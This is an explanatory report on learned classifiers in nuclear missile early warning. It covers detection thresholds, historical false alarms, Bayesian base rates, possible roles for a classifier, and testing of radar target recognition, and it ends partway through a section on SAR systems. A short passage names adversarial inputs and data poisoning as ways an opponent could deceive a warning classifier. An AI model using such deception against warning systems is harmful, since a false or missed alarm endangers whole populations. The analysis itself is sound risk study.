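# Reliability of learned classifiers in early warning under novel conditions

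## How missile warning works and what a classifier would do in it

Missile early warning means detecting ballistic missiles soon after launch and telling national leaders what is coming, where it was launched and where it is heading. The United States and Russia both run permanent systems of satellites, radars, computers and command posts to do this. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly from one country to the other, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take much less. In that time, officers must judge whether the signals mean a nuclear attack, which neither country's system has ever recorded.

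A learned classifier is a program that assigns sensor data to categories using rules fitted to examples rather than written by hand. It seems well suited to missile warning, which requires quickly sorting many signals into dangerous and harmless, but examples of a nuclear attack are hard to obtain. The military has been trying since the 1970s to make machines identify objects in radar and infrared images, a field known as automatic target recognition (ATR). Its researchers have had the same problem even with tanks and trucks, which are far easier to photograph.

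### The American warning chain

One of the most detailed public descriptions of the American missile warning system is SI 534-16, a 111-page instruction that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director warns in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) that a newer instruction may have superseded SI 534-16 and that newer equipment may have replaced much of what it covers. However, he thinks the basic design still holds.

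Infrared satellites detect the radiation from a rocket's exhaust plume, as Air University's *AU Space Primer* (2003) explains, so they can report a launch while the motor is still burning. Ground radars then track the missile itself once it has climbed high enough to come into view. STRATCOM's 2011 list includes radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England. A separate set of sensors detects nuclear explosions.

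Dual phenomenology seeks to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, in this case infrared and radar. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate Armed Services Committee, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called it a fundamental feature of the design and an important cross-check on ambiguous data. Satellites detect the heat of a burning motor, while radars detect radio waves reflected from a solid body. Sunlight on a cloud may therefore resemble a plume in the infrared but give a radar nothing to track. The cross-check takes time, though. According to the senators, the satellites report shortly after launch, the coastal radars detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the radars that watch for ICBMs report several minutes after that.

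STRATCOM divides the work on these signals into three steps. *Detection* means identifying an event, such as a launch, against a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. *Discrimination* means analysing the event's direction, location and other characteristics to decide whether it threatens the United States or its interests. *Notification* means sending the result to the command centres by data link or voice. Each step has a rate of anomalous reports. Staff can adjust that rate, but, in the words Hayes quotes, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

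The same document repeatedly demands "unambiguous" warning, which Hayes calls "misleading if not delusional" because real information usually arrives degraded. The demand applies only to strategic warning, one of the two kinds the system produces. Strategic warning concerns attack on North America and goes to the president, the secretary of defense and allied governments. STRATCOM allows "little room for error" in it. Theatre warning serves forces and allies within range of shorter-range missiles, which arrive so soon that regional commanders have adopted a policy of "assured" warning. Here "assured" means that the report will come quickly, and STRATCOM accepts "the increased likelihood of false event reports" in exchange for that speed.

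Both kinds of warning use the same satellites and the same main processing station in Colorado. A classifier at that station would therefore serve two sets of users who prefer opposite kinds of mistakes, and no single setting would suit both.

The theatre rules also define errors. A *false report* is a missile report that an operator released although the event did not meet the release criteria or did not happen. A *mission failure* is an event that met the criteria but for which no operator released a report. *Mistyping* is reporting the wrong class of missile. These definitions apply to the whole chain, including the operators, so a classifier could flag a launch correctly and the event would still count as a mission failure if the operator held the report back. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a theatre report, to guard against slips, but in a crisis the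 site commander may reduce that to one.

### From a signal to a score

Computers were already sorting signals in 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater describe a system that compared each infrared signature with signatures previously recorded from Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground gave similar signatures, and the operators had to keep the system sensitive enough to miss no launch without flooding the command posts with irrelevant reports. The senators called this "a continuing problem", and their figures support this. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences on sensor reports and sensor changes, and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. Four conferences in that period reached the next level, which brings in senior officers. The highest-level conference, which includes the president, had never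 been held.

A learned classifier would do this sorting with rules fitted to data instead of a comparison specified by engineers. In *Preemptive Discussions*, Anand, Arias and colleagues (2021) expected states to introduce deep learning, the family of classifiers built from layers of simple calculating units, in narrow tasks such as image recognition. In STRATCOM's chain, that suggests using it for detection and for identifying missile types. Discrimination leaves less for a program to learn, because it depends largely on where an object is and where it is heading, which engineers can calculate from the physics of flight.

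To train a classifier, developers gather examples and label each one, say "launch" or "harmless". The classifier uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn any input into a score between 0 and 1. A training procedure compares the score for each example with its label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the examples, the scores for launches cluster near 1 and those for harmless sources near 0. The developers then freeze the parameters and run the classifier on new data.

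The program's score is not the probability of a launch, let alone an attack, unless someone has checked it against outcomes and found that it behaves like one. The program also returns a score for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and it cannot flag unfamiliar signals unless its designers add a mechanism for doing so.

To turn scores into reports, somebody must choose a threshold, *t*. The system reports a launch when the score is at or above *t* and reports nothing when it is below. The choice of *t* determines both the fraction of launches the system misses and the fraction of other events it wrongly reports as launches.

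- Detection probability: P(score ≥ *t*, given a real launch).
- False-alarm probability: P(score ≥ *t*, given a harmless source).

Testers estimate both by running the classifier on labelled cases it did not train on and counting the results in a table called a confusion matrix. The example below uses invented numbers for 100 launches and 10,000 harmless heat sources at a threshold of 0.5.

| | Real launch | Harmless source |
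|---|---|---|
| Reported as a launch | 98 | 300 |
| Not reported | 2 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 |

The detection probability is 98/100, or 0.98, and the false-alarm probability is 300/10,000, or 0.03. If the operators find 300 false alarms intolerable and raise the threshold to 0.9, false alarms might fall to 20, a probability of 0.002, but the classifier would catch only 90 of the 100 launches, a probability of 0.90. Each threshold gives one such pair of probabilities. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for all thresholds, with false-alarm probability on the horizontal axis and detection probability on the vertical axis. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line, while a good classifier gives a curve that bends towards the top left corner, which represents catching every launch with no false alarms.

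When STRATCOM adjusts the rate of anomalous reports, it is choosing a point on the ROC curve. Theatre commanders want to catch as many launches as possible and accept the false alarms that result. Strategic warning needs very few false alarms, but it can hardly tolerate the missed launches that come with a stricter threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error at the expense of the other, so engineers need a better classifier or better data to reduce both.

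A classifier with a good curve can still produce mostly false reports. In the table, 300 of the 398 reports are false, and that share grows as real launches become rarer. The curve also describes only the launches and heat sources in the test set. If the missiles, the weather or the sensor change, the scores shift while the threshold stays the same, and the classifier then operates with detection and false-alarm probabilities that nobody has measured.

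### Four false alarms

Four alarms from the Cold War and after appear in almost every discussion of automated warning. They had different causes, and only some of the alarms are relevant to how a machine recognises things.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet strike. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Officers checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no missiles and cancelled the alert within minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified records, reports that NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and that the simulation passed into the live display by a route investigators could not reproduce. Press reports and Forden's *False Alarms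 in the Nuclear Age* instead blame a training tape that someone had loaded by mistake.

The data that day looked like an attack because programmers had built it to look like one. No sensor or program had misread anything, and even a flawless classifier placed after the fault would have labelled the data an attack.

The false alarms of June 1980 came from a communications device. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts with a filler message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from the surviving accounts. At 2:25 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. By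 2:27 the command had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. At 2:31 the display showed 2,020 ICBMs. The alert ended at 2:58. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, it caused another false alarm.

Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts had different numbers. Some details of the cause remain unsettled. Podvig notes that a stray 2 cannot explain a display of six missiles on 6 June. In 1985 testimony, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, blamed the American false alarms on "lax test procedures" as well as the 46-cent chip. But the fault certainly lay after the sensors and the analysis, so a better classifier would have changed nothing. Podvig suspects that a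 sophisticated AI display in place of raw numbers might have made things worse, because a call to NORAD may not settle the matter if nobody there knows how the display was produced.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, was responsible for validating such warnings for the headquarters above him. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had probably caused the alarm. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up, and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle along the edge of the Earth. Its designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected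 from clouds and snow. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite lined up, and high clouds over Montana could have reflected concentrated sunlight into the infrared sensor.

This is an inference, and is presented as one. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different kind of orbit to view the same fields from a second angle, which supports the inference. Reflected sunlight was a foreseen hazard. The system had a program to filter it out, but RFE/RL reports that the program failed.

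Petrov judged the alarm false. His best-known reason is that nobody starts a war with five missiles. A case study by Chatham House, the London policy institute, adds that he had no confirmation from radar, knew that the system was new and unreliable, and had spent weeks debugging its main computer. The console also gave the warning its highest reliability grade, which made him more suspicious because the system should not have been able to reach that grade in those conditions. He later said the odds that the alarm was real were even. Petrov relied mostly on his knowledge of strategy and of the system, rather than on the infrared signal. A classifier trained on missile plumes would have had neither kind of knowledge. Recognizing the high grade as a sign of a fault also took an engineer's understanding of the system. Retellings have exaggerated his role, however. He was one validator near the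 bottom of a chain that ran through warning headquarters and the general staff to the Soviet leader.

On 25 January 1995 the crew of the Olenegorsk radar in north-western Russia detected a large multi-stage rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was a Black Brant XII, a sounding rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch a month before, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), but the radar crew did not know of it. No sounding rocket of that size had flown before, and Forden explains that its path caused concern because it resembled that of a US Trident missile sent to explode a warhead high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger strike.

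Accounts differ on how far the alarm went, and Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares them. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the alert went automatically up to President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase" before officers cancelled it. Podvig doubts that the alert reached Yeltsin, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at three out of ten. In both accounts, a warning system at least briefly misidentified an unfamiliar kind of object as the nearest thing it had been built to detect.

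Two of the four alarms were failures of recognition under novel conditions. The 1983 case is the clear one, because a working sensor delivered a real signal and the software misclassified it. Recognition also failed in 1995, but a message that never reached the radar crew was at least as much to blame, and a classifier with only the radar track might have been unable to tell the two kinds of rocket apart. The 1979 and 1980 alarms came from data-handling faults.

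Two less famous false alarms were also recognition errors. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive, an early warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack because of echoes from the moon. In October 1979, a month before the simulated attack, a radar at Mount Hebo tracked a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false launch and impact report, which prompted a conference of senior officers.

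### Three kinds of novelty

"Novel conditions" covers several different problems, and a test for one of them may show nothing about the others.

A warning classifier may have to judge events that are rare or new. Anand and colleagues point out that no data exist from a nuclear attack, so developers would have to train on artificial data and test scenarios. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) makes a similar point about nuclear crises in general, which are few and depend heavily on the history of the states involved. Discussions of this scarcity often omit that single missile launches are common. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at the Colorado station, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. A classifier can therefore learn from real examples to identify a hot spot as a rocket plume. There are no real examples from which it could learn to recognize a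 pattern of plumes as the start of a nuclear war, and its probability of detecting one can be measured only on substitutes for a real attack. The research rocket of 1995 was also a new event, because it was a new kind of harmless object.

**Changed surroundings.** A familiar event can also occur under unfamiliar conditions. Soviet engineers knew about sunlight on clouds and had designed both the orbit and the software around it, but they had not encountered that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. Seasons, sensor wear and new orbits can all produce such changes. So can a crisis, and Messmer regards the gap between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to safe use. Unlike for rare events, measured error rates exist here, but they stop being accurate when conditions change, and the classifier's output may give no sign of this.

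**Deliberate deception.** An opponent may alter an object or signal so that the classifier gets it wrong (an adversarial input), or corrupt the training data in advance (poisoning). Anand and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to construct an adversarial input without access to the training data or the parameters. No enemy caused any of the four false alarms, but Hart and Goldwater were already worried about this in 1980. They wrote that the controllers had coped with erroneous data, and asked whether they could have coped with a real attack that came just after it. Average error rates are a poor guide to this risk because the opponent chooses the cases and will look for those where the classifier does worst.

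A real attack could well present all of these difficulties together. It would be unprecedented, it would come during a crisis unlike the months in which engineers tuned the system, and the attacker would have strong reason to interfere with the sensors first.

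## Choosing the classifier's role and its permitted error rates

A missile warning system could use a classifier for anything from spotting a broken sensor to sending the president a warning. The role determines how much harm a wrong answer can do and whether anyone has a chance to correct it, and therefore how many errors of each kind the system can tolerate. Someone has to choose the role before deciding how good the classifier needs to be.

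### Six possible roles

The table lists six roles, roughly from least to most consequential. In the first row, the errors involve equipment faults. In the other rows, a miss involves a real launch or attack, and a false alarm involves a harmless event.

| Role | What a miss causes | What a false alarm causes | Who could still correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faulty sensors | Bad data stays in use | Operators distrust a good sensor | Technicians and operators, by checking with the sensor site |
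| Removing clutter | A launch never reaches the display | Some clutter stays on the display | For a miss, only another sensor; for a false alarm, the operator |
| Drawing an operator's attention | The operator looks at a launch late or not at all | The operator wastes time | The operator, who still has all the data |
| Typing a missile | An attack missile gets a harmless label | A research rocket or test gets a threatening label | Operators, by comparing the label with the flight path |
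| Combining sensors into an assessment | Commanders hear that there is no threat | Commanders hear, with confidence, of an attack that is not happening | Commanders, if they can see the raw data |
| Issuing a warning without review | No warning goes out | Leaders receive a false warning | Only the people who receive it |

If a classifier that removes clutter deletes a real missile's track, the operator cannot correct the mistake because they never see the track. A radar might detect the missile minutes later, but its report would then arrive without the infrared report that should support it. Designers can avoid much of this danger by having the classifier rank tracks instead of deleting them, although a busy operator may never reach the bottom of the list.

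Even using AI to find faulty sensors carries some risk. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests using it to look for odd patterns in sensor readings, since technical failures have caused several false alarms. A mistaken fault report in peacetime leads to a phone call. It could do more harm during a crisis, according to the nuclear scholar Bruce Blair, quoted in the *Appendix and Supplement* to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). Blair wrote that NORAD took the possibility of sabotage behind an unexplained sensor outage seriously enough to count an outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack.

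A misidentified missile type is easier to catch because the flight path gives an independent check. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, explains that NORAD's system treated even a scheduled test launch like any other and calculated where the missile would land. A classifier's error about the missile type would not affect that calculation, as long as the engineers kept the calculation separate from the classifier.

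Combining sensors is a larger step, because commanders may see only the combined result. In June 1980 officers recognised the false data partly by checking the sensors directly. Hart and Goldwater report that Strategic Air Command afterwards changed the instructions for its duty officer, who had until then alerted the bomber crews at any indication of attack. In most conditions, the officer now had to compare the data directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD before alerting the crews. A program that merged all the data into one assessment would still need to let officers make that comparison.

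If the classifier issued warnings without review, nobody could correct an error until it had reached the leaders. Marsh describes Bereanu's earlier model, in which a false alarm automatically triggers the American launch system, then the Soviet warning system and then the Soviet launch system. Marsh objected that people stood between these steps. An unreviewed classifier would remove some of those people, though the president would still have to order a launch.

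### What the Pentagon is building and seeking

The best-documented current project is a clutter filter. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a Space Force article, reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A team led by Anita McCorvey proposed using machine learning to reduce the number of false tracks that operators see. The software examines dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, and labels it real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, the team found that the software could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event.

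The developer, Northrop Grumman, gives the reduction as 70%, not 80%, on its *Ground Systems* page. Operators would still see about 240 false tracks for each real one if the reduction were 80%, or about 360 if it were 70%.

The claim that the filter lost no real events is harder to interpret, because the Space Force article does not give the number of real events in the trial. If the trial had the same mix as daily operations, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real ones. A filter that discards one real launch in 50 would still have almost a one-in-five chance of losing none of the 83. That mix also implies about five real events a month, whereas Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift, so the two figures probably refer to different things.

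The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by early 2025, but it is unclear whether that happened. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still describes the filter as something Northrop was developing in 2024. In September 2025, Space Operations Command accepted FORGE, a new data-processing system for its warning satellites, and the filter may or may not run on it.

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, requested a much more ambitious system, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It would combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It must show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Its alerts would include confidence scores and support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop,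 or automated workflows", and direct links to other machines would "drive automated command-and-control". The request covers missile threats broadly and does not mention nuclear warning, but it calls for a classifier that combines data from different sensors and would allow one that acts without human review.

DIU's solicitation, which closed to offers on 24 September, gave figures for delay and data flow but not for missed threats or false alarms. Companies must provide documents so that the government can evaluate their models and test data. They do not have to be able to validate a model against representative operational cases, though DIU lists this ability as something that would set a bid apart.

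Private firms are also pairing up to put AI into missile defence, including Northrop Grumman with Camgian and BAE with Scale AI (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). Falcone (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, wrote that Russia and China, like the United States, had begun to discuss AI in nuclear command and control, which is evidence of interest but not of a working system.

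### Why most attack alarms would be false

Suppose that a warning system examines 10,000 candidate events a year and that each has a 1 in 10 million chance of being an attack, which amounts to one attack in about a thousand years. The classifier has a detection probability of 0.99 and a false-alarm probability of 0.0001. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real chance of an attack.

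The classifier will raise about one false alarm a year, since 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. Bayes' rule gives the chance that any particular alarm is real. With *p* for the base rate, *d* for the detection probability and *f* for the false-alarm probability, the rule is:

P(attack, given an alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The numerator is the chance that an event is an attack and sets off the alarm. The denominator adds the chance that the event is harmless and sets off the alarm. With the numbers above, this gives 0.000000099 / 0.0001001, or about 0.001. The classifier catches 99% of attacks and flags only one harmless event in 10,000, but an alarm from it has about a 0.1% chance of being real.

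The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by *d*/*f*, which is 9,900 here. That is strong evidence, but the odds before the alarm were only 1 in 10 million.

The base rate of attacks is higher in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that a US-Russian crisis would last 13 to 30 days. In 30 days the example system would examine about 820 events. If there is a 1% chance of an attack during that month, the base rate rises to about 1 in 82,000 events, and the same alarm has an 11% chance of being real. If the chance of an attack is 10%, the alarm has a 55% chance of being real. So even with the same classifier, the chance that an alarm is real depends on the base rate.

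The threshold also affects how believable an alarm is. The table gives three invented settings for the same classifier, using the 1% figure for the crisis.

| Threshold | Detection probability | False-alarm probability | False alarms a year | Chance an alarm is real in peacetime | Chance an alarm is real in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Middle | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.1% | 11% |
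| High | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 52% |

At the high threshold, an alarm is far more likely to be real, but more than 99% of peacetime alarms are still false. The classifier also misses one attack in ten at this threshold.

The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An alarm is justified when the chance of an attack times the harm of missing it exceeds the chance that the event is harmless times the harm of a false alarm. For a classifier that only draws attention, a false alarm wastes a few seconds. If missing a launch is a million times worse than that, the classifier should flag any track with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being a launch. A classifier that issued warnings without review could help start a nuclear war by mistake. If that is about as bad as missing an attack, the chance that an alarm is real must be at least a half. In peacetime,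 the example classifier could reach that level only if it raised about one false alarm in a thousand years.

The example simplifies by treating an attack as one event and by keeping the false-alarm probability constant during the crisis. A large attack would produce many events, and Marsh notes that a massive launch is easier to judge than a single missile. If unfamiliar activity made false alarms ten times as likely, the 11% in the middle row would fall to about 1%.

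People can also give a crisis too much weight. According to Blair, NORAD in effect weighted strategic intelligence, infrared satellites and ground radars equally, and positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence report of attack. Tension and one false alarm could therefore have been enough for such a report. In the example, the crisis raises the odds of an attack about 120-fold and an alarm raises them 9,900-fold, so weighting the two equally would greatly exaggerate the evidence from the crisis.

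### What the published counts measure

Real counts of false alarms are hard to use in such a calculation because people have counted different things. The article *Let's go No-LOW* repeats a well-known 1986 figure from the Center for Defense Information, a research group. The group reported that warning systems had generated 20,784 false indications of missile attack on the United States from 1977 to 1984, and that more than 5% had required a second look.

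The figure probably counts meetings that mostly had nothing to do with a suspected attack. Marsh reprints NORAD's totals for 1977 to 1983, when the command posts held 17,796 routine missile display conferences. If the larger figure counts the same thing, 2,988 took place in 1984, which is consistent with the years just before. Routine conferences, which Hart and Goldwater also counted, did not concern "threatening or ambiguous missile launches". The command posts called another 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats, equal to 5.6% of the routine number, which would explain the "more than 5%".

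The 999 conferences are a better measure of how many alarms needed a judgement, but they don't give a steady error rate either. The yearly count rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference.

Only six alarms in those years went on to the next level, the threat assessment conference. Marsh treats all six as false alarms, but Hart and Goldwater's account shows that in one of them the sensors had correctly detected real missiles. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected path of one looked unusual. A classifier that reported four launches would have been correct if its job was to detect launches, but would have raised a false alarm if its job was to detect attacks.

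The classifier's role therefore determines which count of cases matters. A clutter filter now receives about 78,000 candidate events a year, nearly eight times as many as in the example. A program that assesses attacks would receive far fewer cases, and NORAD's records from those seven years contain only six that reached senior officers.

### Models of accidental war

Several researchers have used NORAD's counts to estimate how often a false alarm might lead to war. Their answers depend mostly on how much confirmation leaders would wait for.

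Marsh compares two policies. Under *launch-on-warning*, as Marsh defines it, the president may fire after a warning from one kind of sensor. Under *launch-under-attack*, both infrared and radar must report the attack. Marsh assumes that serious false alarms arrive at random, about once a year. With launch-on-warning, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year, if the president were willing to act on such weak evidence. With launch-under-attack, a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first to leave time for a mistaken response. The chance of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so the expected wait is at least 19,467 years. This difference depends on the assumption that the two sensors' false alarms are independent, and a single cause that affected both sensors would remove much of it.

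Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, reached the more alarming conclusion that if both superpowers adopted launch-on-warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They argued that both expected to adopt it in a serious crisis because they would have no time for anything else. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that retaliation would follow automatically if officers took too long to resolve one. NORAD defined false alarms more narrowly, and a president can always decline to fire.

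Barrett and colleagues allow for that refusal. They use a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a disaster, and give most of its inputs as ranges. For instance, they assume that the most likely rate of US-Russian crises is one every 50 years. In a preprint of their paper, the median chance of a mistaken launch is 0.9% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. The median drops to 0.3% if leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times.

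These numbers reflect a lack of evidence as much as the level of risk. There is no historical case of leaders facing a top-level false alarm during a crisis, so the model allows their probability of launching to be anything from 0 to 1. For calm periods, it relies on one case, the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident.

The model is more useful for showing where a classifier might help. It assumes that officers need an average of *y* minutes to resolve a false alarm and have *w* minutes before leaders must decide. The chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is *e* raised to the power −*w*/*y*. With central values from Barrett and colleagues' ranges for the United States in a crisis, officers take 3.5 minutes on average. They have about 20 minutes for an apparent ICBM attack, so 0.3% of alarms remain unresolved. For an apparent attack from a nearby submarine, they have 3.25 minutes,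 and 40% remain unresolved. If a classifier halved the average time needed, the submarine figure would fall to 16%, but the ICBM figure would barely change because it is already close to zero.

There may be simpler ways to gain time. Barrett and colleagues estimate that the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would require no new software.

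In this model, halving the number of false alarms reduces the risk by less than half. The model uses the number of past alarms that officers did not escalate to estimate how readily they would escalate another, so fewer alarms provide less evidence of restraint. This effect comes from the method of estimation, since a filter installed today would not erase the record of officers' past caution.

### The case for and against

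The strongest practical reason to use a classifier is the volume of data. McCorvey wants to reduce what operators have to read and evaluate until "all they have to do is make the final decision". Falcone, a US Navy officer, says that people who see false tracks all day examine each one less carefully and become more likely to miss a real missile. Removing false tracks could therefore reduce both false alarms and missed missiles. Falcone calls this evidence anecdotal, but it is plausible, because nobody can carefully examine 1,200 false tracks to find one real one.

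Anand and colleagues also see a chance to give decision-makers more time, but Marsh's timeline suggests that the gain would be small once a missile is in flight. Infrared detection takes about two minutes and the system's first evaluation about 30 seconds. Radar then takes another three to seven minutes to confirm the launch, mainly because the missile has to come into its view, and a faster classifier cannot shorten that wait. In Marsh's example of a submarine attack with a 12-minute flight time, the president has zero to three minutes to decide. Anand and colleagues also hope that AI will spot preparations before a launch. This could save much more time, but it is a different and harder task than classifying a plume.

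The main argument against using a learned classifier is the lack of real attacks to learn from, a point made by Falcone and by Anand and colleagues. This matters little for a clutter filter, which can learn from archived tracks, but a program that assesses attacks would need substitute data. Falcone expects developers to use wargames, and cites a study in which players used nuclear weapons in two of 26 strategic games. No president has used nuclear weapons since those games began, so a classifier trained on the games might predict nuclear war too often.

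Agahi makes the related objection that AI may detect launches well but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Supporters can reply that DIU's tool would take in intelligence reports as well as sensor data. The reports would give it more context, but they would not add examples of nuclear attack.

Anand and colleagues also warn that operators may be unable to tell why a deep-learning system reacted as it did, and may trust it too much when a crisis demands speed. Falcone accepts the danger of over-trust and would train operators to be "critical consumers of data", but also cites experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed the human alternative. A classifier that raised attack alarms would encourage this reaction, because nearly every alarm its operators saw would be false.

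To address opacity, DIU requires "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". Tracing an alert back to its sensors would help officers make the kind of check that exposed the false data in 1980. It is less clear that a confidence score would help. In the worked example, the same alarm has a 0.1% chance of being real in peacetime and an 11% or 55% chance in a crisis, so a score that is accurate one month may be badly wrong the next. Correcting the score requires an estimate of how likely an attack is, and with a five-second limit, someone would have to enter that estimate into the program before the alarm arrived.

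The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Falcone wants commanders to adopt the technology "deliberately and purposefully", Agahi wants it to support human judgement, and Anand and colleagues want states to be selective about where they use it. All of them could accept a classifier that ranks tracks and keeps the low-ranked ones available to the operator. Their arguments give much less support to using a classifier to assess an attack, and none of them proposes letting one issue a warning alone.

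## Testing in conditions the training data did not cover

A classifier's error rates hold only for the conditions in which they were measured, even if it only ranks tracks for an operator. A commander who hears that a filter removes 80% of false tracks should ask which satellites supplied those tracks, in which seasons and from which parts of the world. Researchers in automatic target recognition (ATR) have asked such questions for decades. They mostly study military vehicles in radar images, because they can park a tank in a field, record it from every side, then move it and see how the results change.

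### Writing down the conditions

Most public tests of automatic target recognition use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes from many points along the sensor's path into one detailed image. SAR works at night and through cloud, but small changes in conditions can alter the image greatly. *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues, 2016) defines operating conditions as those present while the sensor takes an image, but lists only those that change how the target looks. The table sorts the main conditions by sensor, target and surroundings, and gives possible counterparts for missile warning.

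| | Vehicle in a radar image | Missile plume in an infrared image |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Frequency, polarisation, resolution, noise, calibration, viewing angle | Wavelength band, sensor wear, orbit, viewing angle |
| Target | Type and version, direction it faces, turret position, open hatches, added equipment | Missile type and version, motor, stage of flight, number of launches at once |
| Surroundings | Type of ground, trees, nearby objects, anything that hides part of the vehicle | Cloud, snow, season, position of the sun, fires and other heat sources |

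Testers of automatic target recognition systems call conditions *standard* when they match or nearly match the training conditions, and *extended* when they differ. Snow is an extended condition for a classifier trained on summer images but a standard one for a classifier trained on winter images. A claim that a classifier works "in extended conditions" therefore means little without a list of the conditions in its training data. El-Darymli and colleagues expect standard conditions to be uncommon in real use. They also warn that a change of conditions can make one target look like another, so the classifier may name the wrong vehicle rather than just miss the right one.

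### From the Lincoln Laboratory system to MSTAR

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the field to statistical work on radar images in the 1970s. It credits Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with building the first SAR ATR system in 1993. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes that system's three stages, which were still the most common design when El-Darymli and colleagues surveyed the field.

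1. The *prescreener* looks for bright spots. For each cell of the image it takes the brightness *x*, and the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of 80 cells around it. It passes the cell on if (*x* − *μ*)/*σ* exceeds a threshold.
2. The *discriminator* rejects natural objects such as trees. It measures how much the brightness varies inside a vehicle-sized rectangle, how the brightest points are arranged, and how much of the total power comes from the brightest 5% of them.
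3. The *classifier* compares whatever remains with stored images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer, using 72 views of each. It chooses the best match, or calls the object clutter if no match scores at least 0.7.

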